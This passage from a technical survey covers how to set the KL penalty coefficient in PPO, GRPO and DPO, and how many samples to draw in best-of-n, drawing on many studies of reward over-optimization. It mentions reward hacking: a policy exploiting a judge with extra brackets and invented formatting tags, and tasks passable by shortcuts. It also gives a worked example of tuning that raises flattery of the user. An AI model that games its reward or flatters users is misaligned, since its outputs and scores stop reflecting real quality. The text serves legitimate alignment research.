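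Some studies change other settings along with β, which makes their sweeps harder to interpret. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared three values of β and got the best results with the middle one, 0.03. It also adjusted the weight on an exploration bonus to keep the product of the two constant, so the result can't be attributed to β alone. In online DPO, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports higher gold ratings at smaller values of β, down to 0.002.

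### How much of the limiting β does

The best-performing values in these sweeps are much lower than would be suitable if training reached the exact solution of the penalized objective. In that solution, a one-point lead in score multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.02. At either value, a policy that reached the optimum would almost never give the lower-scoring response, even if the one-point gap were a reward model error.

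A rough calculation shows how far away that optimum is. Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying each response's probability by exp(r/β) then raises the average score by 1/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The resulting policy is at a distance of

KL = 1/(2β²)

This gives distances from the reference of 50 nats at β = 0.1, 200 nats at 0.05 and 1,250 nats at 0.02. Real scores do not extend that far, so the true distances would be smaller. Stiennon and colleagues' policies, trained at β = 0.05, finished 14 to 19 nats from the reference, far below the 200 calculated here. Under the same assumption, keeping a fully optimized policy at 15 nats would require a β of about 0.18.

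Ziegler and colleagues measured how far training falls short of the optimum, using a known sentiment classifier as the reward. They estimated the best possible reward at each KL by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them with the formula for the optimum. After 2 million training continuations, the length of their main runs, the policies still earned much less reward than possible at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap.

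At typical values, β mostly slows the policy's movement away from the reference model during training, without stopping it. For example, when the KL divergence from the reference is 15 nats, a β of 0.05 subtracts 0.75 points from the average reward. How far the policy moves also depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps. A sweep over β therefore finds the best value only for the learning rate and step count used in the sweep, and a team that later doubles the length of training will probably need a different β.

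### Why a value of β does not transfer

Published coefficients differ by a factor of ten or more. Meta used 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models and 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter ones. The Allen Institute for AI tried 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 in the PPO stage of Tülu 3, which rewarded answers that a program could check. It is hard to tell from these numbers which project kept its policy closer to the reference, because a coefficient's effect depends on several other choices.

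**Reward scale.** The penalty's effective strength depends on β relative to the size of the rewards, as the exact solution implies. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) calls this the relative penalty scale. If the standard deviation of scores is 0.5 for one reward model and 3 for another, β = 0.05 is six times as strong a penalty with the first. To account for this, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled every reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses. Meta also rescaled Llama 2's rewards, partly to balance them against the penalty.

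Ivison and colleagues did not rescale their rewards, and they report that PPO was quite robust to large differences in range between reward models. This seems to conflict with the algebra. A likely explanation is that they standardized the advantages, which measure how much better each action turned out than expected and determine the size of each update. When the penalty is small compared with the reward, standardizing removes most of the effect of the reward's scale. The penalty then has little influence, and the learning rate and number of steps limit the optimization instead.

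**Advantage normalization.** Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, draws several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average from each score. The original version also divides the result by the group's standard deviation, s, and then applies the KL penalty separately. This shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as multiplying β by s would. With β = 0.04, the effective coefficient is 0.08 on a prompt where s is 2, and 0.004 on a prompt where s is 0.1. The penalty is therefore weakest where the reward model scores the responses almost equally, and those small differences may be mostly noise. Ono and colleagues used Dr.GRPO, a variant without the division, so their values of β apply to the raw reward scale.

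**Where the penalty enters, and how it is estimated.** Implementations of PPO for language models usually subtract the penalty from the reward. GRPO's original version adds it to the loss instead. This changes what the penalty does, because training follows the slope of the loss. Both methods estimate the KL from sampled responses. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio whose average defines the KL divergence,

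k = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

Subtracting βk from the reward discourages drift, as intended. Adding βk to the loss instead, and differentiating it on a fixed batch of responses newly sampled from the policy, has no effect on average, however large β is. The gradient of k equals the gradient of log π(y|x), which averages to zero over the policy's responses because their probabilities always sum to 1.

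GRPO's original version avoids this problem with a different estimate,

ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)

This estimate also averages to the KL divergence and is never negative. But its gradient on a fixed batch of fresh responses averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. That divergence penalizes the policy mainly for no longer giving responses that the reference policy gives.

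The two divergences differ most when the policy loses variety. In the earlier example, the reference policy flatters the user in one response out of ten. If tuning raises this to 99% and changes nothing else, the usual divergence is 2.2 nats and the swapped one is 3.8. At 99.9%, the usual divergence rises only to 2.3, while the swapped one rises to 5.9. Two projects with the same β can therefore penalize a loss of variety very differently if one uses the usual divergence and the other uses the swapped one.

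**Response length.** The KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens. A drift of 0.02 nats per token adds up to about 0.5 nats over the 24-token continuations that Ziegler and colleagues trained on, and to about 20 nats over the 1,024 tokens that Ivison and colleagues allowed. At β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.02 points of reward in the first case and about 1 point in the second. If responses grow longer during training, the penalty on each one grows even if β stays the same.

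Response length also limits how well a target KL transfers between projects. A target of 10 nats does not depend on the reward scale, which makes it more portable than β, but it allows much less change per token in a long essay than in a single sentence. The peaks also differ between projects with similar response lengths. Ono and colleagues' Pythia policy peaked at 100 nats on summaries of at most 53 tokens, while Stiennon and colleagues' summarization policies finished below 20 nats.

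### Setting the threshold on reward instead

Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids choosing β by hand. Practitioners instead choose a level of proxy reward at which to stop, and an algorithm adjusts the weights during training. Moskovitz and colleagues applied the method to several rule-based rewards at once, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted it to a single learned reward model.

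In the adapted version, the researchers first train a policy with PPO and no KL penalty, and plot its gold score against its proxy reward. The proxy reward at which further gains stop helping becomes the threshold, c. They then train a policy to stay as close to the reference as it can while still reaching c. A standard way to solve such a problem is to give the constraint a weight, λ, and maximize

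λ · ( E[r] − c ) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The algorithm raises the reward weight λ while the average reward is below the threshold c and lowers it when the average goes above c. For any fixed λ, this objective has the same best policy as the ordinary penalized objective with a KL coefficient of β = 1/λ, so the algorithm effectively learns β during training. With several rewards, each has its own threshold and weight, and the algorithm also learns how to balance them.

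A reward threshold c is easier to interpret than a coefficient, and the scale of the reward no longer matters because c is on the same scale. Choosing c requires an extra training run that continues past the point where a held-out measure peaks. A team could instead keep the best checkpoint from that run. A second run is worthwhile only if approaching c with a penalty gives a better policy than reaching it without one.

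There is some reason to doubt that it does. If the penalty raises only the proxy reward at a given KL, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a constrained policy would reach c at a smaller KL from the reference, before its gold reward peaked. The threshold would therefore be too low, though it would err on the side of caution.

### Lowering β or moving the reference policy

A team that wants a strong penalty early in training and more freedom later can lower β as training goes on, or keep β fixed and periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. After each reference reset, the measured KL drops to zero, so the policy can move further from where it started.

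In theory, training in several stages has the same best policy as one long run with a smaller KL coefficient. Each converged stage multiplies the probability of a response by exp(r/β), so i stages multiply it by exp(i·r/β), as would a single stage with a coefficient of β/i. Five stages at β = 0.1 should therefore match one long run at β = 0.02.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found otherwise in experiments that trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a large reward model as the gold judge. For Pythia 1B, no fixed value of β achieved as high a gold score as resets did. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries.

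| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The researchers attribute the gain to changes late in each stage. After a reset, the reward rises quickly and then levels off. The gradients and the policy's sensitivity to small changes in its parameters shrink only after the reward levels off. The proxy reward model also becomes more accurate on the policy's responses during this period. On this account, resets help because they keep a policy training after its reward has stalled, which lets it settle where the reward model is more reliable. A lower β lets the policy move further but does not have this effect.

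The size of the advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. On AlpacaFarm, the same researchers found that resets gave about the same win rate as an ordinary KL penalty for two model sizes and a lower win rate for the third (49% for resets, 53% for the penalty). The baseline's win rate also varies widely between studies. Ono and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, trained Pythia 1B on the same task with the same gold judge and a tuned fixed penalty. Their win rate was 21%, compared with 62% in this study. Differences in the proxy reward model or training length could explain the gap.

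Resets take many more training steps. They also mean that β limits only how far the model moves within each stage, not its total distance from the original model. A team that resets repeatedly therefore needs a separate measure of total drift and a separate rule for when to stop.

### Setting β to zero

Removing the KL penalty saves the compute needed to run a reference policy alongside the one in training, and it lets the policy move further from the reference to increase its reward. The GLM-5 and Kimi recipes omit the penalty, although Kimi's practice may have changed, since *Gradient Regularization* cites a 2025 Kimi report as keeping it for stability.

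Some recipes for training terminal agents, which are models that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, omit the KL penalty. *Tmax* (2026) trains open Qwen models on about 13,500 such tasks, with a program checking whether each one succeeded. *CoTrace* (2026), which builds on the Tmax code, describes Tmax as using no KL penalty. *Terminal-RSI* (2026) uses PPO, also without a KL penalty.

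On Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks, Tmax training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 49% to 66%. Scores also rose on two kinds of task outside the training set, from 46% to 55% on SWE-bench Verified and, with the same tools, from 72% to 93% on AIME, a mathematics competition. This is evidence against the common worry that training with β = 0 makes a model forget earlier skills. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, an objective without the penalty does not refer to the original model, so nothing in it discourages such forgetting. However, coding and mathematics are closely related to terminal work, and these scores do not measure qualities such as tone or honesty.

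The Tmax comparisons vary the dataset, the model's size and the software around the model, but not β, so they show that training without a penalty can work well, not that it works better than training with a small one. Runs were often unstable and tended to collapse after about 300 steps. The researchers reduced this with higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, more attempts per task and more reliable computing infrastructure. They also excluded tokens from an update when the training and generation software assigned them different probabilities, and they evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the best one. Several of these measures therefore provided some of the protection that a KL penalty might have provided.

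The checker's quality had a large effect. Tmax used a language model to find and repair faulty tasks, including some that a policy could pass by taking shortcuts. Training on the repaired tasks gave a score of 66% on Terminal-Bench Lite, while training on the unrepaired tasks gave 60%.

*CoTrace* restored a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) when it adapted the recipe. It trained in short stages of about 2,300 attempts, with 8 attempts per task instead of 32, and used the penalty to keep updates stable with so little data. This suggests that the case for β = 0 depends partly on having enough data for accurate updates. However, *CoTrace* gives the small amount of data as a reason for the penalty without basing this on a comparison.

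### Whether the case for β = 0 extends to learned rewards

*Gradient Regularization* has the most useful comparison because it tests the KL penalty with three kinds of reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with and without the penalty, and tuned its strength. They measured win rates on AlpacaFarm when the reward came from a learned reward model, and accuracy on GSM8K when it came from a language model judge or an exact checker.

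| Reward in training | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Exact checker | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Exact checker | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |

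The KL penalty helped in every test with a learned reward model or a judge. With an exact checker, it made no real difference for the larger policy, and the smaller one did 8 points worse with the penalty. In the worst failure, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained with a judge and no penalty, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The judge gave high scores to wrong responses even though it was given the correct answer. In a similar run, the researchers saw the smaller policy exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

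These models are small, and the 1.5-billion-parameter results on GSM8K appear to come from single runs, so the exact sizes of the gaps are unreliable. Their direction agrees with OpenAI's human ratings for InstructGPT, which were poor at β = 0, and with Ono and colleagues' results, in which the gold reward collapsed at β = 0.001 even with an added method for discounting unreliable rewards. Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty did not improve gold reward at a given KL conflicts with this pattern. But they compared policies at the same KL, and a team that removes the penalty and changes nothing else will usually end up with a higher KL.

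Prolonged training can do harm even when an exact checker supplies the reward. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the unpenalized policy in *Gradient Regularization* kept its accuracy on the easiest questions after step 250 but lost about a point on most of the harder ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, its accuracy on a single attempt barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The policy was concentrating on solutions it already produced often and losing others. Neither study shows that a KL penalty would have prevented these losses.

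Many recipes combine exact checkers with learned rewards, so a single β for the whole run is a compromise. A team could instead apply the penalty only to prompts that a reward model or a judge scores. The results in the table suggest this would work better, though none of these studies tried it.

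## Setting the coefficient and training length in direct preference optimization

DPO's coefficient β comes from the same KL-penalized objective that PPO uses, but in DPO it only shapes a loss on a fixed set of preference pairs. PPO samples responses from the policy during training, so it can estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference and penalize it. DPO doesn't sample responses, so it never measures that divergence, which also depends heavily on the learning rate and the amount of training.

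### The DPO loss

The best policy for the penalized objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Any policy therefore implies a reward, and a team can fit that implied reward to preference data directly. Z(x) would be very hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. What remains is β times the margin

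m = log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) )

and the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models becomes the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β · m )

The margin m is how much tuning has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It starts at 0, which implies a 50% preference for the chosen response. An implied preference of 73% requires β·m = 1, which is a margin of 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. With a smaller β, the policy therefore has to change more to reach the same implied preference.

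### Why β does not cap the divergence

Lambert expects direct methods to make over-optimization easier to manage because they allow fixed KL distances. That would hold if training ended at the exact solution of the penalized objective, but it usually doesn't, for three reasons.

Most pairs have only one label, so the loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin m grows, whatever the value of β. If many people had judged the pair and 73% had preferred the chosen response, the average loss would be lowest at β·m = 1 and would rise if m grew further. Conflicting labels on similar pairs somewhat limit the margin, but often it stops growing only because the updates become small or the data runs out.

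The loss also ignores every response outside the pairs. A policy can widen the margin by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor, and the lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has judged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, in which labelers compare the first two and split evenly. If the reference policy gives those two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the tuned policy does too, even if it almost always gives the third response.

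Finally, β changes the speed of training. The slope of the loss with respect to m has size β·σ(−β·m), which is β/2 at the start. With plain gradient descent, halving β therefore halves the first update. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models training as stopping once this slope falls below some tolerance τ, which gives a final margin of

m = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 )

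for β above 2τ. At or below 2τ the policy never leaves its starting point. The margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks again for larger values. In runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the final KL was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and it barely moved at the smallest β.

Those runs used plain gradient descent. Most projects use adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradients and hide much of the effect until β is very small. At common values, lowering β still usually increases divergence, but the amount depends on the learning rate.

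The loss is a poor guide for choosing β because it depends only on the product β·m. Kruzhilov trained one policy at β = 0.01 and another at β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points.

### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

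Rafailov and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of over-optimization in DPO. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. They also tested two related losses: IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a fixed target margin, and SLiC, which is zero once the margin is large enough. Each run made one pass through the data. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one on 256 held-out prompts.

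With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. At low β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after about 25% of the data, or roughly 180 updates, and then got worse as the policy kept changing. The researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the position of the peak is approximate, and a win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points. Still, the pattern held across many runs and also appeared in a smaller test with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data. A single pass through the data can therefore be several times too long.

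Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, which is essentially the form of their best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data confirm a peak but are not enough to determine which law describes it.

Model size mattered more than it had in Gao and colleagues' experiment. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter policy moved much further from the reference model and over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest policy was more robust. This is probably because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Policies trained with IPO moved less at the same β and over-optimized less, as its fixed target would suggest.

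Rafailov and colleagues tested whether longer summaries caused the hump in win rate, since DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for length in its data. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs changed the win rate at a given KL but did not remove the hump, and may have made it worse. Length also explained more of the implied reward in small models and in runs held close to the reference policy, so a high β does not prevent a model from learning to write longer answers.

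### What later experiments add

*GroupDPO* (2026) gives more recent evidence on how β and training length interact. It tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with a variant of DPO that compares groups of responses, and reported average scores on six mathematics benchmarks at an intermediate checkpoint and at the last step, 1,139. These runs used an ordinary language-modelling loss alongside the preference loss.

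| β | Intermediate checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 (step 500) | 46.5 |
| 5 | 50.7 (step 600) | 47.2 |
| 10 | 51.2 (step 600) | 50.4 |
| 15 | 51.1 (step 1,100) | 49.6 |

The intermediate scores were almost the same for every β, but the low-β runs lost about 4 points by the end. At β = 15, the score fell 1.5 points in the last 39 steps, which is probably noise, so the small loss at β = 10 is weak evidence of a real decline. These results suggest that a higher β mainly reduces how far the score falls when training runs too long. In a run at β = 2 without the language-modelling loss, the average fell from 38.2 at step 200 to zero.

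In the largest study of DPO settings, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters across grids of learning rates and β values. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination would beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons, and the worst combinations left the model worse than it was before DPO. The study does not measure KL.

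Validation loss was nearly useless for finding the good combinations. The setting with the lowest loss was on average 62% of the way from the best to the worst in chat quality. This agrees with Kruzhilov's algebra and with Rafailov and colleagues, who found that neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward predicted DPO's win rates. The best setting also depended on the type of benchmark. At 4 billion parameters, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best results on chat benchmarks and one five times higher gave the best results on benchmarks with fixed answers, both at β = 0.01.

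Settings also transferred badly between datasets and model sizes. Mahadik and colleagues repeated nine combinations on UltraFeedback, a different preference dataset. For the two largest models, the best combination on the original data was the worst of the nine on the new data. The best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model among the settings tested on both.

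Short runs on the target model worked better. The ranking of settings after 30% of training had a correlation of 0.85 with the final ranking at 4 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion. But if low-β runs peak early, as in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, an early comparison will make them look better than they turn out to be, so a team that chooses a setting early should keep checking it as training continues. Each combination had only one training run, so some of the differences between neighboring settings may be due to chance.

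### How open recipes choose β and the learning rate

Research papers often tune β first. *Pre-DPO* (2025) fixed the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷, tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1, and then tried four learning rates for each of the two best values. This takes 15 runs instead of the 28 needed to try every combination, but it can miss the best one, because a β that does badly at one learning rate may do well at another. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) found that lower values of β gave higher scores but varied more between runs, and settled on 0.05 as a compromise.

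The Allen Institute for AI does the reverse. For *Olmo 3* (2025), its team fixed β at 5 and swept the learning rate and the number of preference pairs. They did so because performance rose to an optimum that depended on the task, after which more tuning hurt. With one β for all the models, the learning rates were very different:

| Model | β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
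| 7B Think | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 32B Think | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

A β of 5 looks like an extremely tight constraint next to the 0.01 to 0.1 of other recipes, but it is on a different scale. Olmo 3 uses a length-normalized loss, adopted from the institute's earlier Tülu 3 recipe, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log( π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x) ) − (β/|y_r|) · log( π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

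where |y| is the length of response y. If both responses have 50 tokens, β = 5 gives the same loss as β = 0.1 in standard DPO. At 500 tokens it matches 0.01, and at 5,000 tokens, a plausible length for a reasoning model, 0.001. Normalization thus weakens the effective β for long responses, so that the same change per token counts equally at any length. No single conversion factor works for a dataset with mixed lengths, and when the two responses in a pair differ in length, they get different weights.

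A published β is therefore easy to misread. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses both versions of the loss in the same set of experiments, with β = 5 for the normalized one. In a standard DPO trainer, that value would be hundreds of times too high for responses of a few hundred tokens.

### Changing β by batch or by example

A single β treats clear and doubtful pairs alike. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, found that the best value depended on the data. When the two responses were close in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%, but when the rejected response was much worse, a higher β helped. Their method therefore sets β for each batch:

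β_batch = β₀ · ( 1 + α · (M − M₀) )

β₀ is the usual coefficient, M is the batch's average gap in implied reward, M₀ is a running average of that gap, and α controls the strength of the adjustment. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a batch whose gap is 0.5 above average gets β = 0.13. The method also drops 20% of each batch, mostly pairs with unusual gaps.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge, the full method raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 51.5% to 57.1%. Changing β without dropping any pairs gave 55.2%. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, changing β alone accounted for less than 1 point of a 6-point gain. Wu and colleagues tested nine values of α and five filtering ratios but kept the baseline at the usual β = 0.1. Small values of β worked better in their own sweep on this kind of data, so a better-tuned fixed β might have narrowed the gap.

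Setting β separately for each pair made the results worse. On a mixture with 40% clear-cut pairs, standard DPO won 29% of comparisons, the batch rule won 35%, and the per-pair version won 17%.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a different per-pair rule, ε-DPO. They estimate how well policies trained with a slightly lower or higher β would separate the two responses in each pair, by shifting the current policy's token scores slightly away from the reference policy's (for a lower β) or toward them (for a higher β). If the lower β would separate the responses better and the higher β worse, the pair gets β/(1 + ε). In the opposite case it gets β/(1 − ε), and otherwise β stays the same. The average β across the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. With ε = 0.01, each step changes β by about 1% at most, but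 100 steps in the same direction would change it by a factor of 2.7.

Both methods report gains on AlpacaEval 2, here as win rates corrected for length.

| Method | Model | Standard DPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Mistral 7B | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| β-DPO | Llama 3 8B | 40.4% | 43.4% |
| ε-DPO | Mistral 7B | 26.8% | 35.6% |
| ε-DPO | Llama 3 8B | 40.3% | 46.4% |

The ε-DPO baseline had a better-tuned β. Lee and colleagues took its β of 0.01 and its scores from *SimPO* (2024), which tuned every method it compared and warned that earlier studies may have under-tuned their baselines. For their own method, they searched 12 combinations of learning rate and ε. Because they copied the baseline scores, however, differences in training or evaluation between the two teams can be mistaken for an effect of the method. The table suggests how large such differences could be, since the standard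 DPO scores for Mistral differ by almost 6 points between two papers that both say they follow SimPO's setup.

Lee and colleagues also ran a more even comparison on Anthropic's dialogue data, training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with each method at the same four starting values of β. The best ε-DPO policy beat the best DPO policy. All runs used the same learning rate, so tuning it separately for each method might have improved either one's results. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an independent test in which β-DPO won 57.6% of comparisons with standard DPO on 224 prompts. The margin of error for that many prompts is about 6.5 points.

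The reason for the gains is less clear, because the two rules tend to move β in opposite directions. β-DPO raises it when the implied reward gap is large, while ε-DPO tends to raise it when the gap is small. Raising β strengthens the update on a pair when β·m is below about 1.3 and weakens it above that. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a similar reversal in SimPO's loss and argues that it makes β hard to tune. Adaptive rules therefore change how much each pair contributes to training as well as how far the policy may move. Neither the β-DPO paper nor the ε-DPO paper reports a fair test, which would give standard DPO an equally large joint search over β, learning rate and training length.

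## Choosing the number of samples in best-of-n

Best-of-n has no learning rate or step count that changes the effect of n, but the right n depends partly on how the winning response is used.

Some systems show the user the response that the reward model scores highest. These systems have to generate n responses to every question, but a bad choice affects only one answer. Other systems use the highest-scoring responses as training data, which Meta calls rejection sampling. They generate the n responses only once per prompt, but the model being trained then learns from any that the reward model overrated.

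Fine-tuning a model on its best-of-n winners over several rounds also multiplies n. If a model perfectly imitates best-of-n, the best of m samples from it is equivalent to the best of m × n samples from the original model, because each sample is already the best of n. Six rounds of best-of-10 against one reward model would therefore amount to best-of-1,000,000, or about 13 nats of KL divergence. This is an extreme case, since fine-tuning imitates the winners only roughly and teams often retrain the reward model between rounds, but a modest n in each round can still add up to strong optimization.

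### How published systems chose n

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-based web browser, and returned the best of several answers. With a fixed amount of computation per question, they could use a larger model or draw more samples. To compare these options, they scored answers with a 175-billion-parameter reward model trained on separate comparisons. The efficient combinations were best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for one with 13 billion and best-of-64 for one with 175 billion.

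The compute budget set the limit here, and measured quality only determined how to divide it between more samples and a larger policy. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time, a lead of about 0.75 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, or 0.13 for each doubling of n. Doubling the policy's parameters raised the held-out score by roughly 0.09. These gains are close enough that it makes sense to use compute on both. Sampling 64 answers was efficient for that budget, but the measurements did not show that quality peaked there.

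For Llama 2, Meta used best-of-n to make training data. It sampled several responses per prompt from its 70-billion-parameter chat model, then fine-tuned that model and the smaller ones on the highest-reward responses. Meta found that, up to 100 samples, the highest reward rose with the number of samples while the median stayed flat. It treated the gap between them as the potential gain from this fine-tuning.

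Those curves cannot show where quality starts to fall, because they plot the score of the same reward model that selects the samples. In describing the method, Meta calls the number of samples K but does not give its value or relate the choice to compute or a held-out measure. Meta did compare whole model versions using a second reward model trained on other data, and saw no sign that the two reward models were diverging.

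*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports "typically between 10 and 30" samples per prompt, again for training data, and gives no reason for the range. Compute was clearly a concern, since Meta adopted a memory-management method that more than doubled sampling throughput. Meta left best-of-n out for tool use after seeing no gain on its benchmarks. Winning responses sometimes contained buggy code, which Meta addressed with a different filter rather than a different n. It had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade code for correctness and style, and kept only responses that passed on both.

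The effect of a given n depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are. For a tuned Llama 2 model, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest maximum reward among 10 to 100 samples, and the best temperature shifted as training went on. In Llama 3's multilingual data, however, high temperatures caused responses to switch languages unnecessarily, and Meta settled on 0.6 for the final round.

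Diminishing gains in the proxy reward are by themselves a reason to stop at a few dozen samples. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n can score higher on the reward model than a single response from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The table also gives the expected lead in score if scores are normally distributed.

| Samples (n) | Highest possible win rate | Lead over the average score, in standard deviations | Upper bound on KL (nats) |
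|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 97% | 2.04 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 5.91 |

Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 30 triples the compute and raises the expected reward-model score of the best sample by half a standard deviation. A further increase to 100 more than triples the compute again but raises the score by slightly less.

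Beirami and colleagues also offer a closer estimate of the KL divergence than the usual formula, which gives the upper bounds in the last column. Their estimate requires only ε, the reference policy's probability of the winning response. For long responses, ε is tiny and the estimate matches the formula, but for short ones the estimate levels off at log(1/ε) as n grows. If the top-scoring response has a probability of 10%, the divergence levels off at about 2.3 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. A team that uses the formula to keep short answers within a divergence limit will therefore choose a smaller n than the limit allows.

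### Calibrating n against gold scores

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the peak from one batch of scored responses. They sample responses from the reference policy and score each with both the proxy and a gold measure. They convert each proxy score into a percentile u, the share of reference responses that score lower, and then estimate r(u), the average gold reward of responses at percentile u.

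The winner of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), so the expected gold reward of best-of-n is

G(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. HedgeTune looks for the n at which a further increase brings no expected gain:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n·log u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 10, this boundary is about the 90th percentile. Raising n slightly moves probability from responses below the boundary to responses above it. At the peak, this shift leaves the expected gold reward unchanged. The algorithm finds the value of n at the peak numerically and rounds it to a whole number.

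Suppose that r(u) = u − 0.5·u^50. Gold reward then rises with the proxy until about the 94th percentile, where it reaches 0.92, and drops to 0.5 at the very top. The expected gold reward is

G(n) = n/(n + 1) − 0.5·n/(n + 50)

| Samples (n) | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 11 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 |

The slope is zero where n + 50 = 5(n + 1), which gives n = 11.25, so the best whole number is 11. The proxy is misleading only in the top 6% of responses, yet best-of-100 achieves only half the gain of best-of-11. The curve is flat near its peak, as is the best-of-n law that Gao and colleagues fitted, and any n from 6 to 22 gives at least 0.80.

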